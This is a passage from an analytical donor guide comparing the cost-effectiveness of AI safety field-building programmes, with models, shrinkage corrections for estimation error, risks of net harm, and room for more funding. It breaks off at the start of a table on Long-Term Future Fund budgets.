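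Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. A trojan is hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The weights are exchange rates, so a professor's weight of 10 means the Center would trade ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of a professor's.

For each participant, the Center calculates

QARYs = r × a × ∫ h(t)·v(t)·p(t)·d(t)·s(t) dt

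over the 60 years after the programme starts. Here r is the role and a is ability. Inside the integral are hours worked, relevance, productivity, the discount for time and the chance of still working in AI. The Center does this once with the programme and once without it, and subtracts the second result from the first. It then multiplies by the number of participants and divides by the cost in millions of dollars. In its simplest example, a $100,000 programme gets 100 scientists to spend 1% of their time on adversarial robustness for 60 years. With no discounting, that is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1M.

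Subtracting the research that entrants would have done anyway greatly reduces the credit given to the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a leading machine learning conference. The Center assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered would have worked on trojans anyway, and that the other half worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1, which made their average relevance 5.05. After the competition they moved 2% of their research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. The competition gets credit for the difference of 0.10, and would get about 50 times as much without the subtraction.

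These are the results for all the programmes, with two hypothetical variants and two baselines in which a donor simply pays a researcher.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper NeurIPS workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
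| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
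| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist baseline can be checked by hand. The Center assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on trojans, which have a relevance of 10, so the year counts as 100 before adjustments. Without the money, the scientist would have done irrelevant work, so nothing is subtracted. At a discount of 20% a year, research spread evenly over the next 12 months is worth 0.896 of research done today, which leaves 89.6. A reply in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* attributes the rest of the reduction to productivity slightly below the career peak. A factor of 0.94 gives 84, and dividing by $0.5M gives 168, which rounds to 170.

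The tenfold ability in this calculation is a generous assumption. One reader looked for it in the published code and found every ability setting equal to 1. If the scientist were of average ability, the baseline would fall to 17 QARYs per $1M, and every programme except the Atlas Fellowship would exceed it.

The student programmes score low partly because their participants start work late. Adjusting for productivity, for people who leave AI and for the time discount cuts the Atlas Fellowship's score about 70-fold and the professional events' scores about 14-fold. A donor who discounts research by 20% a year values one research year today as much as six research years eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. A donor who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers can study more advanced models, values one research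 year today as much as 0.23 of a year eight years from now. The two donors differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of training undergraduates, even if they agree on everything else.

A QARY counts only technical research, so the models leave out the Atlas Fellowship's other aims and cannot compare any of these programmes with advocacy or policy work. The Fellowship's organisers were too busy to check the inputs, and the Center tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism.

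### The $5,200 social and the $65,000 competition

The social scores 74 times as high as the Trojan Detection Challenge. The Center published its results at each stage of the calculation, so readers can see where that factor comes from.

| QARYs per $1M after including | Social | Competition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 1,800 | 19 |
| participants' roles | 77,000 | 690 | 112 |
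| ability and relevance | 394,000 | 5,500 | 72 |
| productivity, staying and time | 29,000 | 390 | 74 |

The largest part of the difference is the cost per participant, about $15 at the social and $300 in the competition. Participants' roles add another factor of six, because many professors came to the social, many engineers entered the competition, and a professor has 100 times the weight of an engineer. The competition changes what its participants work on by more than the social does, which reduces the difference somewhat.

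But the $15 buys very little contact, since the Center counted everyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes, a number it estimated roughly. A reader who went through the code found that the average attendee's research was supposed to become about 25% more relevant, rising from 0.206 to 0.257. The social is credited with about half a QARY for each of its roughly 312 attendees. The reader found this surprising for a social event, and wondered whether the Center knew of some especially valuable collaboration that began there.

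Another reader asked where such estimates came from. The Center replied that it had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after. It added that the ranking hardly depends on these beliefs, because the assumed effects on relevance differ only about twofold between programmes, while costs per participant differ twentyfold. The reader answered that this holds only if the beliefs are wrong by the same factor for every programme. The objection seems right, because if the social's real effect were a tenth of the assumed one and the workshop's estimate were correct, the social would score 2,900 and fall behind the workshop. The Center also warned that it had made most of its assumptions after "a short moment of thought" and later adjusted them for consistency.

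Relevance is also a matter of opinion, and the Center noted that two plausible views of it could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold. The hypothetical prize resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge, but its topic, keeping AI systems from seeking power, has a relevance of 100 instead of 10, which makes its benefit 19 times as large. The benefit rises more than tenfold because the entrants' existing work already has an average relevance of 5.05, and only the gain over that counts. Moving 2% of the work to a topic with a relevance of 10 raises the average by 0.1, while moving it to one with a relevance of 100 raises it by 1.9.

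Each score is also an average at one budget. Spending $1M at the social's rate would require about 190 equally good socials, and the Center acknowledged that socials are much harder to scale than workshops or prizes. The hypothetical cheaper version of the workshop gives a rough idea of its marginal value. Removing $75,000 of award money lowers the benefit from 360 QARYs to 250, so the last $75,000 buys 110 QARYs. That is about 1,500 per $1M, or 45% of the workshop's average. The Center set the curve behind this calculation largely by intuition.

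### The cost of one more researcher

Counting new researchers takes fewer assumptions than counting QARYs. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, studied a programme that puts newcomers into small project teams for a few weeks, each with a research mentor. They looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the full group, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and Holton and Yagudin concluded that the camp had plausibly changed their careers.

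They also surveyed alumni of every camp. Of the 24 who answered, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

From this they estimated that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organisers proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants. On these figures, the cost per additional researcher ranges from $6,000 (ten researchers on a $60,000 budget) to $60,000 (five on a $300,000 budget). Their summary gives the two intermediate figures, $12,000 and $30,000.

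For comparison, they used the Long-Term Future Fund's records. A grant for someone to build research skills cost $53,000 a year on average, and a grant for an AI safety researcher cost about $80,000. They tentatively concluded that creating researchers through the camp does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project.

Eight people are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the four survey respondents were the only converts among all 249 alumni, the rate would be 1.6% and each new researcher would cost $37,000 to $187,000. Most of that range is above the fund's $53,000. Arb also disclosed a conflict of interest, since the camp's organisers paid it $10,000 for the study and its directors were alumni of the camp. But Holton investigated independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed.

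Ryan Kidd of MATS, the mentoring programme, objected to comparing the cost of a new researcher with that of an existing one, since the field can't have existing researchers without first gaining new ones. He thinks training and mentors are scarcer than money. He also pointed out that some of the camp's alumni went on to MATS. One described going from the camp to an online course, then two rounds of MATS, then a grant for independent research. Each of these programmes could count the same person as a success, so a donor who added up their figures would count some researchers more than once.

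Holton also tried to convert the result into QARYs. Assuming ten research years per new researcher, at $30,000 each, gave 333 QARYs per $1M, about the same as the Center's undergraduate stipends. A reader replied that at a 20% discount even an endless career adds up to only five years, and that a research engineer counts for a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half of the recruits become scientists, which gave about 75. If recruits need three years before they start, the figure halves to about 38. These revisions changed only the estimated value of a new researcher and used no new information about the camp.

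### Looking back at grants and organisations

A donor can also check whether earlier grants worked. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web and two online forums for signs of what 23 grants had achieved after at least two years.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
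| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30–40%, which he found disappointing at first but perhaps right for a fund that takes risks. In his table, however, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Leaving out the six grants with little information raises the rate to 65%. He had first assumed that those six projects had failed, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find.

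These ratings compare each grant with what Sempere expected of it, so they don't measure which grants did the most good per dollar. One grant of $39,000 helped Robert Miles make videos about AI alignment. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He called this cheap, but he did not know whether the videos lead viewers to become researchers or donors. He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work fared much better, and a donor can check a grantee's past work before giving.

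In the same month, Sempere tried to assess organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future, several of which work on AI, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). For each one, he listed the questions needed to estimate its impact and gave tentative answers. He did not measure impact in a common unit, and he called the field "very far from GiveWell style comparison". He still thought it plausible that some organisations do far more good than others with the same resources.

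Where he did use numbers, his method varied by organisation. For the web forum LessWrong, he treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's work. By that measure, the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 equalled 17 researcher-years, for a site with a staff of about six. But he did not know how many of the posts people would have published elsewhere if LessWrong had not existed. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, he relied on Open Philanthropy's grants to it of $55M and then $8M more. Following another funder may be sensible for a busy donor, but it adds no independent evidence about whether the grants were good.

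Sempere's most useful result on marginal value concerns ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. ALLFED's own model gave a 95% chance that the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety, and a 60% chance that the 100 millionth dollar does too. With Sempere's inputs, those chances fell to about 50% and 15%, although he thought the 15% was probably too low.

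Outside evaluators also make mistakes. By Sempere's own count, his review of grants contained two significant errors and about six minor ones, and an earlier evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three.

### A "GiveWell for AI safety" within a week

On 5 September 2025, the video maker Michaël Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities, such as an estimate, even a rough one, of how much $10M reduces extinction risk. One week later, Abramovitch and Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), which they called early work on a GiveWell for AI safety. They began with video because its audience is easy to measure.

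Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute. They multiply a video's views by its length, by the share of it that people watch (usually taken as 33%), and by three weights. The first is for the audience, where a random person counts as 1 and influential viewers count for more. The second is for how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. The third runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message. The cost includes unpaid time at the creator's market rate.

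Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. By comparison, they estimated that a dollar would buy ten unadjusted minutes if spent paying people the world's average wage to watch, and about eight if spent advertising existing videos on YouTube. Their figures are averages, and they said donors should ideally use marginal ones. They also did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

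The list gave Trazzi's own short videos a score of 18. Trazzi replied that the viewing figures were too low by a factor of about ten, and that the work had cost $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised the score to 389, which would move the videos from near the level of paid advertising to above the range for good channels. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data, but argued that the cost should include Trazzi's unpaid weeks and that $26,000 would be fairer. Trazzi's viewing figures with Abramovitch's cost give a score of about 120. The remaining threefold gap comes from their disagreement over whether unpaid work counts as a cost, so better data would not close it.

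They also disagreed about quality. Trazzi's YouTube channel had a combined weight of 0.2, while Robert Miles's had 12. Trazzi thought his own channel should have 2.7, and noted that his second most watched video is an interview with Miles. He had a stake in the result, but his objection shows how much a score can depend on one person's taste.

A viewer minute is also hard to compare with the other units. Suppose a channel delivers 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and a donor accepts the estimate of 75 QARYs per $1M for AI Safety Camp. The channel is as cost-effective as the camp if every 2.7 million minutes of viewing, or about 44,000 hours, leads to one QARY. The donor can at least consider whether that seems likely, although the comparison ignores any effect the videos have on voters or officials.

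Manifund, the crowdfunding platform where Chen works, also made a broader attempt, which took about 20 hours. It sorted AI safety nonprofits by how they hope to reduce risk and identified six that were working on the safety of superintelligent systems and publicly seeking donations, but did not rank them.

### Why AI safety has no standing evaluator

The people who answered Trazzi's question gave reasons why estimates would be unreliable and reasons why people who have estimates do not publish them.

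Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, stressed that the field changes so fast that estimates soon lose their value. A line of research can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on long trials. She cited one that took eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field had existed. She also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on estimates for AI safety, and that comparing it with global health depends on hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

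Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models, wrote that anyone could make a very rough estimate, but would have to make up numbers that readers would dispute and that would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested stating a set of assumptions and then estimating what an extra $1M would do if they were true. This approach would suit the evidence better than a single ranking. The Center's models already partly allow this, because readers can change the discount rate or the relevance of a topic and rerun the models.

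Chen's reasons concern incentives. AI safety is a small field in which opinions about people and projects spread by word of mouth, and anyone who publishes criticism of colleagues must be able to withstand a hostile response. Large funders and advisers receive money whether or not they publish their analyses, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but mainly for its own clients. Sempere kept his grant-by-grant review private because he feared that a public verdict, possibly a mistaken one, would hurt individuals who had taken reasonable risks.

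The work is also thankless. A forum writer called Larks compared AI safety charities every year until 2021. Replying to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023), Larks called this a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said it was never clear how many people it helped.

The reasons that involve incentives matter to donors because they imply that useful information exists but is hard to get. Someone planning a large gift can privately ask a grantmaker for an opinion that the grantmaker would never publish. A small donor usually can't, and has to rely on outdated published figures.

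Several of those figures describe organisations and programmes that have closed or are closing. When the Center published the MLSS summer course's score, it had already replaced the course with one it expected to be more cost-effective. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Sempere judged largely by its status, shut in April 2024, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). The Long-Term Future Fund, the source of both Sempere's 23 grants and Arb's comparison prices, is closing too. The camps that Arb tracked were much smaller than later ones. The fourth had 32 participants on its ordinary project teams, and the ninth had 130. Even a programme that has not changed would score differently now, because at the Center's discount of 20% a year, research that starts three years later is worth about half as much.

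More recent comparisons are hard to find. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no more evaluations planned after the one on video channels. He hoped others would do more, and said that a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, was looking for people to do such analysis at scale.

Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose charities, instead evaluates the grantmakers. For catastrophic risks, it had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that both are closing and that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026. Only one was available and ready for evaluation, and it funds work on nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can plans another round in early 2027, when the Transformative AI Fund, launched in August 2026, should have made enough grants to be evaluated.

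## Correcting the measured differences for error and for harm

In the Center for AI Safety's models, a conference social scored 74 times as high as a prize competition. The true gap is probably much smaller, because every estimate contains errors and a programme is more likely to top a list if errors raise its score.

### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Suppose 30 programmes are equally good, and an evaluator's estimate of each is off by a random amount. One will still rank first by luck. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the estimate for that programme will be too high by about twice the typical error. With only three programmes, it will be too high by about 0.85 times the typical error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises even if each estimate is unbiased, because the evaluator picks the highest one, which is likely to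 have benefited from a favourable error.

The problem gets worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, but made the errors in half of the estimates four times as large as in the rest. A charity from the less accurate half had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored that half saved nearly twice as many lives.

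### How much of a gap to keep

Estimates of cost-effectiveness are usually wrong by a factor, such as two or ten, so it is easiest to correct them in powers of ten. On this scale a tenfold gap is 1, a hundredfold gap is 2 and a 74-fold gap is 1.87. A programme's estimate is then

m = t + e

where t is the true value and e is the error. Suppose true values vary around a typical value μ with a standard deviation of τ (roughly, their usual distance from the average). Errors average zero, have a standard deviation of σ and are unrelated to t. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is then τ² for the true values and τ² + σ² for the estimates.

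The best straight-line prediction of t from m has a slope equal to the covariance of t and m divided by the variance of m. Because the errors are unrelated to t, that covariance is simply τ². The slope is therefore

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

and the corrected estimate is μ + w(m − μ). This is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the typical value. When a donor compares two programmes of the same kind, μ cancels out, and the share of the gap to keep is w.

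If τ is 0.5 and σ is 1.0, w is 0.25/1.25, or a fifth. A fifth of 1.87 is 0.37, and ten to the power of 0.37 is about 2.4, so the best guess is that the social is 2.4 times as cost-effective as the competition. If σ is also 0.5, w is a half, and the best guess rises to 8.6 times. The table shows how much the 74-fold gap shrinks for other values of τ and σ.

| True differences (τ) | Errors (σ) of 0.5 | Errors (σ) of 1.0 |
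|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 8.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1.0 | 31-fold | 8.6-fold |

The answer is this sensitive because the formula squares both numbers, and converting the result back from powers of ten magnifies any change in it.

Shrinkage can also change how programmes rank. Suppose the typical programme does 100 units of good per $1M and τ is 0.5. A speculative programme with an estimate of 10,000 and a σ of 1.0 keeps a fifth of its logarithmic distance from the typical value, so its estimate falls to about 250. A well-studied programme with an estimate of 1,000 and a σ of 0.25 keeps four-fifths of its distance, so its estimate falls only to about 630 and it becomes the better choice.

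### Where the two numbers come from

Nobody observes true values, so a donor has to infer τ from other fields. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) gives the standard deviation of measured cost-effectiveness in fourteen datasets. The lowest is 0.4 powers of ten, for ways of getting Americans to vote, and the highest is 1.13, for public health programmes in Britain. Measured spread includes error, so the true spread among the programmes studied is probably smaller. But researchers seldom study hopeless programmes, and including them would widen the spread. Narrow fields vary less. The standard deviation is 0.7 for American social programmes that do some good, but 0.5 for those in criminal justice alone. Programmes that bring people into AI safety research are also a narrow group, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting point.

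The best evidence for σ comes from cases where people have estimated the same thing twice. A 2006 survey of health programmes credited bednets with 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about 6. The estimate fell 15-fold, or 1.2 powers of ten, partly because donors had already paid for nets in the best places. In AI safety, Trazzi's corrections raised the score of his videos about 22-fold (1.3 powers of ten), and revisions cut the estimate for AI Safety Camp about ninefold (0.9 powers of ten). The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of each one's error, so these shifts suggest a σ of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. But people argue most about the worst estimates, so the typical error may be smaller.

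τ and σ should also reproduce the spread of the estimates. The scores of the Center's seven real programmes have a standard deviation of 1.28 powers of ten. A τ of 0.5 and a σ of 1.0 would give 1.12, which is close enough for so few programmes, while setting both to 0.5 would give only 0.71. But a τ of 1.0 and a σ of 0.8 would match exactly, and would leave a gap of about 14-fold after the correction. The spread can therefore rule out some pairs of values, but it can't establish how much of the variation is real.

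Only errors that differ between programmes belong in σ. If the Center chose the wrong discount rate, the scores of the social and the competition are wrong by nearly the same factor, and the gap between them hardly changes. If it misjudged how much a few minutes at a social changes someone's research, only the social's score is wrong. A donor who counts shared errors in σ will shrink the gap too much.

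The same thing happens if the evaluator has already made a correction. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues that sceptical adjustments to key inputs mostly guard the organisation against the optimizer's curse, though it sees room for improvement. titotal is not fully convinced, since two programmes can get equal scrutiny and still differ in how uncertain they are.

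### How much charities really differ

The choice of τ is part of an old dispute about how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. Many effective altruists think cost-effectiveness is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases do much of the good. The philosopher Toby Ord reviewed 107 health programmes in poor countries and found that the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, and that the top fifth would do about 80% of the good. 80,000 Hours found similar patterns in climate policy and American social policy. Scientific output is also very uneven. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who doubts that charities differ this much, accepts that some academics matter hundreds of times more to their field than others.

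There is a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. If a programme's effect is the product of several factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them, moderate differences in each factor multiply into a large difference in the total.

Part of the measured tail comes from error, though. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Michael Dickens fitted a power law, a curve whose tail is heavier when its parameter alpha is lower, to data on 93 health programmes. He found an alpha of 1.11, although a log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, fitted equally well. When he simulated errors of about 100%, a true alpha of 1.8 was measured as 1.11. Under a simple power law, the top fifth of programmes does 85% of the good if alpha is 1.11 but only 49% if it is 1.8.

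Tomasik's argument concerns what a donor can expect in advance, after long study, from an extra dollar. In his example, charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar through its main work and charity B does 1. Side effects, such as training staff or changing how other donors think, add 30 units to A's total and 6 to B's, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147. Outstanding charities also attract other funders, which lowers the value of the next dollar. Tomasik suspects that charities within one field usually differ by less than a factor of about five.

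A reply, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), points out that side effects may multiply the main effect instead of adding to it. If the multiplier has the same average for two charities, an expected 1,000-fold difference between them stays 1,000-fold.

Both arguments apply to AI safety, but to different comparisons. The multiplying argument suits programmes that work in the same way, such as the social and the competition, which both try to shift the research of people already in the profession. Tomasik's argument matters more for programmes with low scores and broad aims. Suppose every programme in the Center's table also has side benefits worth 50 QARYs per $1M. The ratio of the social's score to the competition's falls only from 74 to 66, but the ratio of the social's score to the Atlas Fellowship's falls from about 6,000 to about 530.

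A few research projects may turn out to matter enormously, but if nobody can tell beforehand which ones, all the projects are equally good bets for a donor. Mainly for this reason and because of measurement error, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the average one, rather than the 8 to 20 times found in the data. On a log-normal curve, that implies a τ between about 0.2 and 0.6. If few pairs of charities differ by more than Tomasik's factor of five, τ is about 0.25, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. With a σ of 1.0, raising τ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the corrected gap from 1.3-fold to 2.4-fold.

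### Programmes that do harm

A ratio cannot meaningfully compare a programme that does good with one that does harm. If one programme does 100 units of good per $1M and another does 50 units of harm, the ratio between them is −2. If the second does only 1 unit of harm, the ratio is −100, even though the second programme is now less harmful. The shrinkage formula also uses logarithms, which negative numbers don't have, so it assumes every programme does at least some good.

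That assumption often fails outside health. About 19% of the 370 American social programmes in the 80,000 Hours data made people worse off. The others produced an average of $22 of benefit per dollar, but the average for all 370 is about $16. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that the reasons to expect a few charities to do enormous good are also reasons to expect a few to do enormous harm.

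The most discussed danger of AI safety work is that it makes AI more capable sooner. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) notes that people have raised this worry about training models on human ratings of their answers, and now raise it about research into models' inner workings. Funding and training programmes can have the same effect if they supply AI companies with skilled staff.

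Safety work can also give false reassurance. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many closely track general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. *When is AI safety research harmful* explains that real progress can also do harm, because developers may accept more risk than society would. Suppose a company will release a system once the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Research that lowers the risk from 12% to 8% then leads to a release that would not otherwise have happened, and everyone else faces an 8% risk instead of none.

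Better control over models also helps whoever controls them, including people who misuse them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of these methods may make catastrophic misuse more likely, though neither paper calls for ending the research.

Advocacy can provoke a political backlash. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, considers warnings about this mistaken. His group, ControlAI, has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 support its campaign for binding rules. This is good evidence that frank talk about extinction does not put off most lawmakers who agree to a briefing, but weaker evidence about polarisation, which would appear among opponents and probably later.

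A programme can also do harm by drawing people or money away from better work. Tomasik gives the example of a charity that sends homeopaths to poor countries. If 5% of its donations would otherwise have gone to a good health charity, then through this effect alone, each dollar it raises does harm equal to 5% of the good that a dollar does at the health charity. The same reasoning applies when a well-funded safety group hires someone who was doing more useful work elsewhere.

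### The dispute over bringing people into the field

Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds training, events and student groups, and gave away more than $150M in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she accepts that such work can misrepresent ideas, alienate possible allies or empower people who make things worse, but thinks its benefits have substantially outweighed these harms. In her team's 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% named something the team had funded among the four main influences on their careers. This result suggests that the programmes change careers, but it doesn't show whether those changes do good.

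In the discussion of the same post, a critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to bring people into the field, and that if those companies count, such work has probably done far more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She thinks a world without that movement would have gained little time and would face the same dangers more blindly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the benefits should be counted just as broadly. But he thinks some of this work is predictably very harmful, chiefly when it steers people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI.

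The critic's case concerns the average effect of past spending. Bergal also argues that so much money now flows into AI from elsewhere that one more training programme can hardly speed it up, and this matters more for the next dollar. According to the discussion, alumni of MATS hold about eight safety jobs for every job making AI more capable. By that count, the programme does net harm only if one person making AI more capable undoes the work of more than eight people in safety. That seems unlikely for an ordinary engineer, though not for the founder of a leading company.

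### Entering a chance of harm

Harm belongs in the estimate as a subtraction, in the same unit as the good:

expected value = G − p × H

Here G is the expected good after shrinkage, p is the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm if it happens. A programme with several separate risks needs a p × H term for each.

Some people think the chances of good and harm are nearly even. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has described the odds that his own work in AI safety does good overall as "worse than 51/49". Schmied puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at about 60%, but stresses that he holds this view loosely. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the expected value is 2% of the possible good at odds of 51 to 49, and 20% at 60 to 40. If a donor expects the bad outcomes to be larger than the good ones, the expected value could be negative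 at either odds.

Harm also matters more once shrinkage has narrowed the gaps. Suppose programme X does 100 units of good per $1M with no real risk of harm, while programme Y has an estimate 74 times as high and a small chance of doing 600 units of harm. At face value, Y does 7,400 units of good, and even certain harm would leave it ahead of X. If shrinkage cuts the ratio from 74 to 2.4, Y does 240 units of good, and a 20% chance of harm lowers that to 120. Y falls behind X if the chance of harm exceeds 23%, so the donor only has to judge whether it does.

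## Finding out what the next dollar buys at one organisation

Even a corrected estimate usually describes money that a programme has already spent. To judge a new gift, a donor has to find out what the organisation would do with more money. Its room for more funding is how much more it can spend before the good done by a further dollar falls below a level the donor chooses, usually what the donor's best alternative would achieve. The same organisation may have room for $2M if the donor would accept 20 units of good per $1M, but for only $300,000 if the donor could get 60 units per $1M elsewhere.

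### From the accounts to the next step

The donor first needs the organisation's planned budget, its reserves, the grants that funders have committed, and a guess at what other donors will give anyway. Suppose a research group has these plans for next year.

| Total spending | What the latest step pays for |
|---|---|
| $2.0M | the current staff |
| $2.6M | two more researchers |
| $3.2M | a policy office |

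The group holds $900,000, wants to end the year with $500,000, and has $1.4M in committed grants, so it can already spend $1.8M. It is asking donors for the remaining $1.4M of its budget. The group says in its appeal that donations keep the current staff employed, which is true of the next $200,000. But if its regular donors usually give $500,000, spending will reach $2.3M without any new donors, and a further gift helps pay for the two extra researchers.

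Public pages are a poor guide to these figures. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, examined 18 AI safety proposals that were open in July 2026. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, was listed with $0 awarded on one funding site but had already raised about $52,000 on another. Abram Demski, also an independent researcher, had enough money to last through 2026 and a further $100,000 waiting on his page. The Foresight Institute was asking for $503,000 and had revenue of $9.36M in its 2024 financial year. All three may still be good places to give, but a gift would pay for a later step in their plans than a reader of the appeal might think.

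The donor can next ask what the organisation would do with nothing from them, with half its funding gap, with all of it, and with more than it has asked for. The last answer is often the most useful. If the plans for extra money are vague, the organisation has probably run out of good ideas for now.

The donor can then estimate the value of the next step. If the group's current staff do 100 units of good for $2M, its average is 50 units per $1M. The two new researchers would cost $600,000, and the donor might expect 15 units from them, or 25 per $1M. If the donor could get 30 per $1M elsewhere, and other donors will cover the current staff anyway, the group has no room for more funding by this donor's standard, even though its website shows a gap of $1.4M. The group's record still matters as evidence of how well its managers choose people and projects.

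A plan also depends on whether the organisation can hire. A donor can ask how many people it hired last year, how long its vacancies stayed open, and who would supervise the newcomers. If the group's research lead can take on only one more person, half of the $600,000 will go unspent. Coefficient Giving dealt with a similar worry at Resolution by making $52M of its grant depend partly on hiring, and a smaller donor can do the same by pledging a sum for each person who starts.

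Finally, the value of the next dollar depends on what happens if the funding gap stays open. The organisation might close, shrink, postpone a project or draw on its reserves, or another donor might step in. In 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, appealed for urgent support under a heading that gave June 2025 as the end of its funding. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records that the appeal raised $135,000, mostly from people to whom the platform gives a budget to distribute. That money may well have helped Apart survive. But the appeal's wording was still online a year later, when FutureSearch found Apart operating with about four full-time staff on project grants and partnerships. By then a gift would have affected how much Apart could do, but probably not whether it survived.

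### What each further million would have bought

Few organisations publish answers to these questions. The clearest example comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers worried that donors pictured their money going to the fund's average grant, or even its best one. In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described what the fund would support over the next six months at each of five budgets.

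They worked from real applications. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if its average score passed a threshold. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, added up their costs from the top down, and grouped them by the budget the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang then picked some at random from each group, and Zhang combined these into fictional but representative grants.

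| Six-month budget | Bar | Examples of what the latest step would add |
|---|---|---|
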